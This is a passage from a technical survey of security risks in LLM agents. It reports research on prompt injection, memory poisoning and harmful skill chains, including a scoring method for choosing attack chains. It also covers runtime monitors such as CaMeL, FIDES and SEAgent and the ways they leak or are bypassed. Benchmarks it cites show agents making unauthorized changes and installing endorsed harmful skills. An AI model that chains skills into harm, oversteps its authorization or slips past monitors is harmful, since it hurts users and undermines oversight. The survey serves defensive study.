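Claude never carried out a harmful task planted this way, but it complied with most chains from a user. *AgentDyn* (2026) supports the first finding. Common prompt injections and others written for the specific scenario succeeded at most 5.6% of the time against GPT-5.1 and at most 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also warns that attack methods have fallen behind defenses, so low rates may partly reflect weak attacks. Jiang and colleagues also planted text that agents saved in their memory as the user's preferences, and this attack succeeded against Claude 38.8% of the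 time.

For these models, a user who splits a harmful task into ordinary requests seems more dangerous than an outsider who plants text for the agent to read. This matters to a company whose employees use a powerful agent, because it may have put most of its effort into filtering what the agent reads.

### How an attacker chooses a chain of skills

An attacker who wants an agent to combine its skills has to guess which ones it will use together. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoSkill*, automated this guess in August 2026. They describe each skill by the kinds of things it takes in and puts out, such as files, messages or database records. The link from skill *a* to skill *b* has the weight

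w(a, b) = |O(a) ∩ I(b)| / |I(b)|,

where O(a) is what *a* puts out and I(b) is what *b* takes in. A weight of 1 means that *a* supplies everything *b* needs. The score of a whole chain is

Score = (product of the link weights) × r(first skill) × r(last skill),

where *r* is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on whether the marketplace rates the skill's risk as low, medium or high.

Suppose one skill reads configuration files, another turns them into a report, and a third emails the report. The report skill needs files and configuration data and gets both, so the first link has weight 1. The email skill needs a file and a message but gets only the file, so the second link has weight 1/2. If the first and last skills both have the highest risk rating, the chain scores

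1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405.

The score ranks chains higher when they fit together well and have dangerous ends, but it is not a probability. The report skill's risk rating doesn't affect the score because that skill only passes the data along. To find the best chain between two given skills, a program can set each link's length to −log *w*, where *w* is the link's weight, and find the shortest route. Minimizing the sum of these lengths maximizes the product of the weights.

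The researchers tested two attackers on 380 tasks across 76 job roles. The first attacker knows the agent's installed skills and names them in the planted instructions. The second knows only the user's job, so it guesses the likely skills from the marketplace and describes the steps in business language. A chain "forms" when the agent passes the same sensitive data from the first skill to the last. The attack succeeds only if the last skill also has its harmful effect.

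Chains formed up to 83.3% of the time for the attacker who knew the skills and up to 80.6% for the one who didn't, so knowing the skills made little difference to the best results. Both figures are maximums for DeepSeek-V4 on the agent program Nanobot. The averages for the second attacker over all five kinds of attack were lower, especially for GPT-5.4:

| Model | Nanobot: formed | Nanobot: succeeded | OpenClaw: formed | OpenClaw: succeeded |
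|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3% | 25.4% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |

The agent program made a difference too. Gemini formed fewer chains on OpenClaw than on Nanobot but completed more of the attacks.

A language model judged the runs, and the researchers checked its decisions by hand. A bigger problem is that the attacker supplied most of the plan. In one example, the attacker planted text instructing the agent to extract a deployment configuration, format it as an audit report and send it to an external audit team. The agent only had to choose a skill for each step. Liu and colleagues also ran every task without planted text, but they used those runs to measure how well the agent did its ordinary work, so the results don't show how often agents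 form such chains without an attacker's plan.

Liu and colleagues also tested three scanners, each time removing every skill that the scanner flagged as risky. Without a scanner, 63.2% of the chains formed. With one, between 31.6% and 40.8% still formed, depending on the scanner. They correctly conclude that scanning skills one at a time leaves much of the danger in place. But each scanner also stopped more than a third of the chains that would otherwise have formed, so many of those chains depended on skills that had passed the marketplace's audit and would have failed a stricter one.

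### Why longer chains failed more often

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the chain, using DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot:

| Skills in the chain | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35.2% |
| 3 | 55.4% |
| 4 | 37.8% |
| 5 | 33.6% |
| 6 | 21.8% |

The researchers think a skill in the middle helps because it makes the transfer look like routine work. Emailing an audit report that contains passwords is less suspicious than emailing a file of passwords. But each further skill gives the agent another chance to lose the data or abandon the plan.

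This does not mean that a company can ignore long paths. There are usually far more of them than short ones, and the agent needs to complete only one. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, approximate the chance that at least one of *N* paths leads to harm as

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ,

where *r* is the average risk of a path. With 1,000 paths and a risk of 0.1% each, this comes to about 63%. Xie and colleagues offer this only as a rough way of accounting for risk. Like ATAG's multiplied success rates, it assumes independence, so the true chance may be much lower.

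### What the combination adds

A high success rate could mean that the combination made the harm possible, or that the model would have done whatever the attacker asked. To tell which, an experiment has to remove part of the combination and keep the rest the same. Xie and colleagues built a set of such experiments, SCR-Bench, around three ways one skill can affect the use of another. They counted a success only when the harmful change took place in a test environment.

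In the capability-flow experiment, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, one might list the devices on a network and the other might change a device's settings. Agents with only the first skill never caused the harm, and agents with only the second caused it in about 1.4% of trials. Agents with both caused it in 33.6% of trials, averaged over nine models. Explicitly instructing agents to use both skills raised this average only to 35.9%, so the agents that combined them mostly did so without being told.

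The rates for single skills are low partly because success was defined as the agent acting on the same target it had discovered. They still show that the two skills together gave the agent an ability that neither gave alone. How often the agent used that ability without being told to varied by model, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

In the trust-transfer experiment, by contrast, agents could already install a harmful skill, and the combination made them more willing to do so. Without an endorsement, they installed it in 1.1% of trials. After a security-review skill had approved it, the average across five models was 83.9%. The review skill was arguably faulty, since a good inspection should have caught the harmful software, but the result is still a warning to companies that rely on one automated check to approve the next.

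The authorization-confusion experiment tested whether agents mistake advice for permission. On average, ten models approved 15.7% of risky requests when given unrelated background information, 27.0% when given information related to the request, and 34.0% when given strong advice from another skill. Xie and colleagues highlight the rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, a relative increase of 72%. But neither of those two conditions specifies a chain of skills, so the rise shows the effect of context in general. Advice from another skill accounts for at most the further rise of seven percentage points, from 27.0% to 34.0%.

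A model could do well in one experiment and badly in another:

| Model | Capability flow, both skills | Trust transfer, with endorsement | Risky approvals, with strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% | 35.0% |
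| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested | 43.1% |

Even when told to use both skills, Claude Opus 4.5 completed capability-flow chains in only 0.7% of trials, but it installed the harmful skill every time another skill had approved it. Newer versions are not always safer, since GPT-5.5 completed capability-flow chains about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4.

### When the request matters more than the skills

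SkillReact found almost the opposite of the trust-transfer result. In its tests, agents had pairs of skills installed that matched the pattern for this attack, and were asked directly to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the script but did not run it in eight trials and refused in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

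They then gave the same request to six other models and changed only the installed skills:

| Installed skills | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill of the risky pair | 11 or 12 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Installing the risky pair did not make the models more likely to comply. They complied most often with no skills installed, perhaps because the text of installed skills distracted them or made them more cautious. Wang and colleagues conclude that installed skills determine which actions an agent can take, while the model determines whether the agent takes them.

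The control supports only part of that conclusion. The six models had no tools and only wrote replies, so the control measured only their willingness. In the trials with Claude, the agents had a command line, which can download and run a script without using any skill, so the risky pair gave them no new ability either.

The difference from SCR-Bench probably comes from the request. When a user spells out the harmful act, a pair of skills adds little to the request. In the trust-transfer experiment, the agent also had another skill's assurance that the act was safe, which gave it a new reason to agree.

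Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, provide a better test of whether the particular pair matters. In October 2026 they searched 4,000 public skills for pairs that could produce eight kinds of harm, such as leaking credentials or installing a backdoor. Their method, CRIME, splits each harm into two complementary abilities and finds a skill for each. One pair combined a skill that loads passwords and keys from a settings file with one that sends whatever it receives to a web address. They used CRIME to select 70 pairs for each kind of harm, 560 in all, and counted a success only when the harm occurred in a sandbox.

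When the prompt described only an ordinary task, the selected pairs of skills caused the harm 17.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random pairs and 7.1% for pairs chosen because their subject was related to the harm. All the pairs had the same kind of prompt, so most of this difference probably comes from how well the skills complemented each other. This is some of the best evidence that harmless skills can cause harm together when nobody asks for it.

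When the prompt hinted at how to connect the skills, the selected pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

CRIME can also rewrite the skills' instructions until an attack works, which raised the rates with the hinting prompt to 73.8% and 32.1%. Zhou and colleagues describe success with the ordinary prompt as low even after rewriting, but the rate in their table is 52.3%. A skill rewritten to serve an attack is closer to a malicious skill, even though more than 90% of the rewritten skills still passed each of three scanners. For skills published in good faith, the relevant figures are 17.0% and 27.9%.

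### Refusing and failing can look alike

A model may avoid harm because it refuses or because it can't do the task. *Lumen-bench* (2026) distinguishes these by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that uses the same tools. In one pair, the harmless request is to pay an authorized invoice and the harmful one is to request a bribe. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 both made no harmful calls, but Gemini completed all 110 harmless requests and Haiku completed 61. This is good evidence that Gemini refused the harmful requests. For the 49 pairs in which Haiku failed the harmless request, there is little evidence that it refused the harmful one, because it may have been unable to do it.

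Across all models, *Lumen-bench* found 2,733 pairs in which the model completed the harmless request. In 271 of them (9.9%), the model also took the harmful action.

Few chain tests include such a comparison. Li and colleagues say that Magistral Small, the model with the lowest rate in the STAC test, sometimes lacked the ability to finish the attack. The drop in success for chains of more than three skills may have a similar cause. If DeepSeek-V4 lost track of the data in a six-skill chain, a more capable model may not. A company should therefore repeat its tests when it upgrades an agent's model, even if the old model completed very few long chains.

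### When nobody is attacking

Most of these tests involve someone who wants the harm to happen. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 ordinary office tasks with no attacker. The agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs, and about half of those runs included a change visible to outsiders. Among the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorized change. When the instructions were ambiguous, agents overstepped in 38.8% of runs, often by acting when they should have asked.

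*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports a much higher rate for coding agents on harmless tasks. On average, they completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm, so they both completed the task and caused harm about 58% of the time. Programs checked for both completion and harm by running tests, which avoids the problem of a lenient judge. But the tasks are designed to provoke this kind of failure, so the rate in everyday work is probably much lower.

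Neither benchmark shows how often agents combine several permitted steps into an unapproved outcome, because a single careless change also counts as harm.

A company can measure how often its own agent carries out dangerous combinations by replaying real tasks on a copy of its systems and checking for the outcomes named on its map. This takes many runs, because even if the release assistant published nothing in 300 independent runs, its true rate of unapproved releases could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs). At 1,000 runs a day, that rate would mean about ten unapproved releases a day.

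## Checking data flows and sequences while the agent runs

Besides measuring how often an agent takes a harmful path, a company can try to stop the agent at the harmful call. A monitor is a program that receives each tool call before it runs and can refuse it. The simplest monitors judge each call alone, by its tool and arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls such access control a "gate", because it only allows or denies the agent's use of a resource. A monitor usually also has to keep a record of earlier steps to stop permitted calls from combining into harm.

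### Labels that travel with the data

Data-flow control, which researchers usually call information-flow control, attaches a label to every value the agent handles. The label records where the value came from and who may read it. When the agent produces a new value from several others, the monitor combines their labels:

- The new value is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.
- Only people who may read all the sources may read the new value.

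Suppose the invented software company gives its release assistant an email tool. Lee, a customer, asks in a ticket why an integration keeps failing, and Dana tells the assistant to reply. The assistant looks up the integration's record, which contains a secret token.

| Value | Origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Lee's ticket | Untrusted | Lee and staff |
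| Integration record | Trusted | Staff |
| Draft reply, written after reading all three | Untrusted | Staff |

The readers of the draft are

anyone ∩ {Lee, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}.

The company requires every recipient of an email to be authorized to read its contents. Lee isn't authorized to read the draft, so the monitor blocks it. A check on the call alone would have let it through, because the assistant is allowed to send email and Lee is the customer who asked.

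The monitor also refuses if the draft doesn't mention the token. It can't detect which parts of the input the model used, so it treats them all as used. This caution makes the labels safe to rely on, but it also causes most of their drawbacks.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (2025), from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as:

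```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
summary = reader("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email("dana@example.com", summary)
```

The `reader` is a second model that processes the notes but cannot call tools. Text planted in the notes can distort the summary and, if the program has several branches, influence which one runs. But it cannot add a step that the program lacks, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter that runs the program also labels each value with its sources and who may read it, and checks these labels when the program calls a tool.

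*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model answer a question about it. It can also read the text itself, but from then on FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and refuses tool calls that require a trusted conversation.

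Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. Without label rules, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With the rules, none succeeded, with or without FIDES's variables. (Both counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged.) The variables matter for how much ordinary work the agent can still finish:

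| Tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The ordinary agent completed half as many tasks with the rules as without them, and FIDES recovered about a fifth of that loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16.

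Other tests have found similar losses in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw itself, which keeps the usual loop of one call at a time, completed 59 and let few attacks through. *SPA* (2026), a system that plans before it reads, like CaMeL, let only four of 949 attacks succeed without data-flow rules. Turning the rules on stopped those four but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

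The benefit looks smaller still with newer models, because most of the benchmark's planted instructions fail against them even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues spread the AgentDojo tools among several agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate of those two newer models by an average of 13.4 percentage points. The researchers ran CaMeL without any label rules, so this drop comes only from planning before reading the data.

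However, these attacks all plant instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted data, such as a fake transaction in a list that the agent adds up. Against the unprotected agent, planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and planted data 49.1%. CaMeL's normal mode reduced the success rate of planted data to 23.1%, and its strict mode, which also carries labels through the program's conditions and loops, reduced it to zero. The case for tracking data is therefore stronger than the usual benchmarks suggest.

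Some of these attacks are hard to separate from the user's own request with any label rule. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a homeowner who tells an agent, in effect, to let in a daughter whose ID is in a recent message. An attacker adds a line to the message giving a different ID. CaMeL's plan doesn't change, and the agent lets in the wrong person. A rule against using IDs from messages would stop the attack but also lock out the daughter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that four independent systems failed on much the same few cases, one of which asks the agent to follow a document's instructions. It calls this the "semantic limit" of such defenses.

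### Why labels spread, and what helps

Researchers use the term "label creep" for the spread of restrictive labels. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and reads a private record in the fifth. If the agent keeps everything in one conversation, calls 5 to 20 (80% of the task) all carry the private label, even if only one of them uses the record. The monitor may then block a harmless status update in the last call.

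In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this. They simulated tasks of 20 calls divided among several agents, without running a language model. Labels spread least when agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls labeled private was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than when agents had direct links.

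Dividing the work among more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But linking every agent directly to every other takes much more monitoring as agents are added, because *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Five agents have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement left labels on calls that did not need them, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that someone or something has to be able to remove labels.

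One way to reduce unnecessary labels is to work out which inputs the model actually used. *Sightline* (2026) did this for a small model, Qwen3-8B. It removed half of the unnecessary labels and kept the labels on nearly all attacks. Its miss rate was 3.9% of episodes, so a company that adopts it gets a low error rate instead of a guarantee.

A system can also limit how much information an untrusted value can carry. If the assistant needs to know only whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can have the separate model answer yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it. A company can therefore let the agent act on such answers, as long as a wrong answer would do little damage.

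A person can also vouch for the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES that takes the rules into account when planning. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a trusted conversation, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse the email once, whereas an agent that simply opened it would need ten approvals. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it completed slightly fewer tasks overall than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many human decisions.

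Each of those decisions matters more, though, because if the user misses one planted line in the email, all ten calls go ahead. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop any attack they were asked about, but most testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command they were shown.

Their rules can also miss mistakes an agent makes without an attacker. The rules allow a call that sends data out if every recipient may read the data, or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. The second condition assumes the user meant to share the data. If Dana had described Lee's problem herself and the assistant had never opened the ticket, the assistant could have pasted the token into the reply by mistake, and the monitor would have allowed it. A company worried about such mistakes should check the recipients every time.

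#### Helping the agent find a permitted route

A refusal disrupts the task less if the agent can find another way to finish it. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) record every tool's inputs and outputs as rows in a database and write rules about which rows a new call may draw on. In one test, a user asks an agent to buy a shirt again, and an email contains an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills too. A rule requires the product number to come from the user's order history. When the agent tries to buy the pills, the monitor blocks the purchase and returns an explanation of the rule and the name of the table with acceptable products.

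On the AgentDyn benchmark with the model Qwen3 235B, this approach blocked every attack while the agent completed 61% of its tasks. The explanation made most of the difference:

| After the first broken rule | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defense |
|---|---|
| The monitor ends the run | −36.2 points |
| The monitor refuses without explaining | −10.5 points |
| The monitor explains the rule and where to look | +6.5 points |

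Attack success was close to zero in all three cases, so a monitor that ends the run is barely safer than one that explains. But these results relied on rules that a language model wrote separately for each benchmark task, using examples the researchers had corrected. A company would need rules for whatever its users ask. Some AgentDyn attacks also put planted text in the same document as necessary information. For those, the researchers had a language model look for instructions, and that model can be fooled like any other.

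A system can also check an agent's program against rules before it runs. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its steps in Haskell, a programming language in which every value has a type. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from a certain database. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a type that the database lookup produces, so a program that invents an entry fails the type check and never runs. The model then gets the error and tries again. The system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, but someone first has to build a library whose types express the company's rules.

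### Rules over the whole call graph

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps a graph of who has passed information to whom. In one of their examples, a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message, and the message contains a request to uninstall Slack. The graph grows as follows:

1. The user's request adds a link from the user to the messaging agent.
2. The agent calls the tool that reads messages, which adds a link to the tool. The result adds a link back.
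3. The agent passes the request on to a settings agent, which adds a link between the two agents.
4. The settings agent tries to uninstall Slack, which adds a link to the uninstall tool.

Before the last call runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. Each rule has a goal (deny, allow or ask the user), a path and a condition. A rule against sending personal data outside the company might read:

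```text
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND B.object=="EXTERNAL"
     AND B.action=="WRITE"
```

The star stands for anything in between, so the rule applies however many agents handle the data. The conditions refer to labels someone has given each tool in advance, such as whether it reads or writes and how sensitive its effects are. They can also test a call's arguments, such as the address of an email.

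SEAgent blocked every attack in two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. SEAgent also seemed to interfere very little with ordinary work, wrongly refusing only two tasks in a third benchmark, API-Bank. But Ji and colleagues measured security and ordinary work on different benchmarks. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on an outside document, which is where FIDES does so poorly, and the paper does not report how many of those tasks SEAgent allows.

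Both wrong refusals came after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled as unverified. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling it as trusted. That would prevent these refusals, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, attackers could then add malicious content that the system would treat as trusted.

SEAgent labels tools, whereas FIDES can label each value. At TrendAI's simulated support desk, the agent read harmless tickets and secret tokens through the same database tool, so SEAgent would have to give both the same label. A condition on the query's text could distinguish them if whoever wrote it anticipated every way to write the query. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, whereas AWS and SANS recommend denying by default.

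### A rule about the order of calls

None of these labels would have saved the patent application that an agent deleted along with all ZIP files, because no data left the company and every request came from the user. To stop that deletion, a monitor has to know how many copies remain. This takes a small state machine, a list of situations with a rule for what each action does in each of them:

| State | The agent makes a copy | The agent deletes a copy |
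|---|---|---|
| Two or more copies | Allow, and stay in this state | Allow, and move to "one copy" if only one is left |
| One copy | Allow, and move to "two or more copies" | Refuse |

A single call may delete many files, so the monitor has to check them together. Let C(*d*) be the set of files that contain document *d*, and let X be the set of files that a call would delete. The monitor refuses the call if, for any existing document *d* that it protects,

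C(*d*) ⊆ X.

For the patent application, the check goes as follows:

| Call | C(*d*) before the call | X | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the document | {original} | None | Allow |
| Delete the original | {original, archive} | {original} | Allow |
| Delete all ZIP files | {archive} | {archive and other ZIP files} | Refuse |

The rule is short, but keeping C(*d*) correct takes work. The monitor must look inside each archive and compare the contents. It must confirm that compression succeeded before counting the archive as a copy. It must turn "all ZIP files" into a list of actual files and treat overwriting a file as deleting it. It must also detect when a colleague deletes a copy by hand.

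Somebody must also choose which documents the rule protects. Most files exist in only one copy, so a monitor that protected every file would block nearly every deletion. If the user wants to delete a protected document, the monitor could require an enforced approval.

The same approach can handle accumulation, since a monitor that keeps each customer's monthly total can refuse the twelfth $45 credit.

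Researchers have so far studied agents' data flows more than rules about sequences of calls. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily keep a history of calls and check rules against it, but they didn't test this. Summers and colleagues leave rules about several steps to future work. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for statements about order such as "no deletion before a backup". CaMeL writes the whole program in advance, so a checker can look for a forbidden order before the first call.

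### A coarse rule set before the run

A company with no such monitor can still limit what it gives an agent in the first place. Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes input that an attacker could control.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. The list closely resembles the lethal trifecta, except that the last property also covers changes such as deleting a file.

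Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a supervised agent can still do harm if the user confirms a warning without reading it. An agent with the last two properties could publish unreviewed software for a hurried engineer without breaking the rule.

The rule is also easy to misapply if a company looks only at an agent's permissions. By that measure, Cline's bug-sorting agent arguably had only two of the properties, because Cline had not given it the publishing tokens. But the agent could still reach them, so a company should apply the rule to what an agent can reach.

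### Rules that no monitor can enforce exactly

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it. Such a rule has to meet two conditions. It must be possible to judge each run without comparing it with others, and a run that breaks the rule must do so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. The rule about the last copy meets both. A rule that the agent must eventually delete every temporary account it creates fails the second, because the agent might always delete them later. A monitor can instead enforce a deadline, such as no further calls after an hour until the accounts are gone.

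Secrecy fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of planned layoffs and then answers a reporter's question with "No comment". If the agent gives that answer whatever the list contains, the reporter learns nothing, but if it answers "There are none" when the list is empty, "No comment" reveals that layoffs are coming. The monitor records the same calls in both cases, because they differ only in what the agent would have done in another run, with an empty list.

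A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking any message to outsiders after the agent has read the list. This prevents the leak but also blocks every harmless one of those messages. Costa and colleagues consider full secrecy too restrictive for this reason, so FIDES enforces what they call explicit secrecy. This stops the agent from passing secret data directly into a public place, but the agent can still leak information through its choice of calls.

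### When a refusal gives something away

A refusal can also cause such a leak. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of planted text that tells an agent to read a computer's password file and email the result. The monitor refuses the read. If the refusal message is "permission denied" where a missing file would have produced "file not found", the agent knows that the file exists and can say so in the email. The email contains nothing from the file, so its label is clean.

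One answer reveals little, but an attacker can have the agent ask about many files. Ten questions with two possible answers each can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, which is enough for the attacker to begin mapping what a company protects.

Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal and treats the next call as possibly influenced by it. In a small test, ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simpler monitor that tracked only returned data missed them. Three attacks chosen by the monitor's designer are weak evidence of how it would perform in practice. ARM also cannot detect whether a refusal influenced the next call, so it may block harmless calls.

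This problem conflicts with the advice to explain refusals, since explaining them greatly improved task completion in *Environment Steering*. A company can reduce the conflict by explaining only the rule, in words that do not depend on the protected data. For example, an agent can act on the message "You may not read system files", which is the same whether or not the file exists.

### Steps that the monitor does not see

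A monitor can check only the calls that pass through it, and data can lose its labels wherever it travels outside those calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarized it, both correctly treating it as untrusted. But the second agent included the summary in its written request to the third, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user and sent the email.

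Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels on the data. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately and zero with multi-CaMeL. CaMeL already lowers task completion by about 3 points on the industrial tasks, and multi-CaMeL lowers it little further. Multi-CaMeL works only if all the agents use it, and a company cannot require that of an outside supplier's agent.

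A similar gap appears over time. SEAgent clears its graph after each round (a user's request and everything the agent does to fulfill it), because keeping the graph would link unrelated requests and cause false alarms. A separate memory restores the relevant links when a later request draws on an earlier one, but it covers only past requests and tool results. If the agent saves untrusted text to a file in March and reads it in April, the text gets whatever label the file-reading tool has.

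Monitors of this kind don't cover most of the release assistant's path to publishing, because the token exchange and the upload happen on another machine. A sequence rule could stop the assistant from starting the pipeline on a branch whose test commands it has changed, but it could not stop an engineer from doing so. For the later steps, the company has to rely on enforced approvals or identities with fewer rights.

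Each control therefore suits some of the ways in which calls combine better than others:

| Way of combining | Data-flow labels (CaMeL, FIDES) | Call-graph rules (SEAgent) | Sequence rules | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Can block it while labels stay attached | Can block it if tool labels are precise enough | Only crudely, such as no email after a private read | Only for agents with all three properties |
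| State change | No, unless untrusted data drives it | No, unless the path is forbidden | Can block it if the monitor tracks the right facts | No |
| Writing what another program later runs | Can stop untrusted text from shaping the file | Can stop an untrusted source from leading to the write | Can refuse to start the program after an edit, but only for the monitored agent | Only if applied to reach |
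| Arguments | Can reject values from untrusted sources, but not judge what an option does | Can match known patterns | No, unless the rule also reads arguments | No |
| Accumulation | No | No | Can block it with a running total | No |
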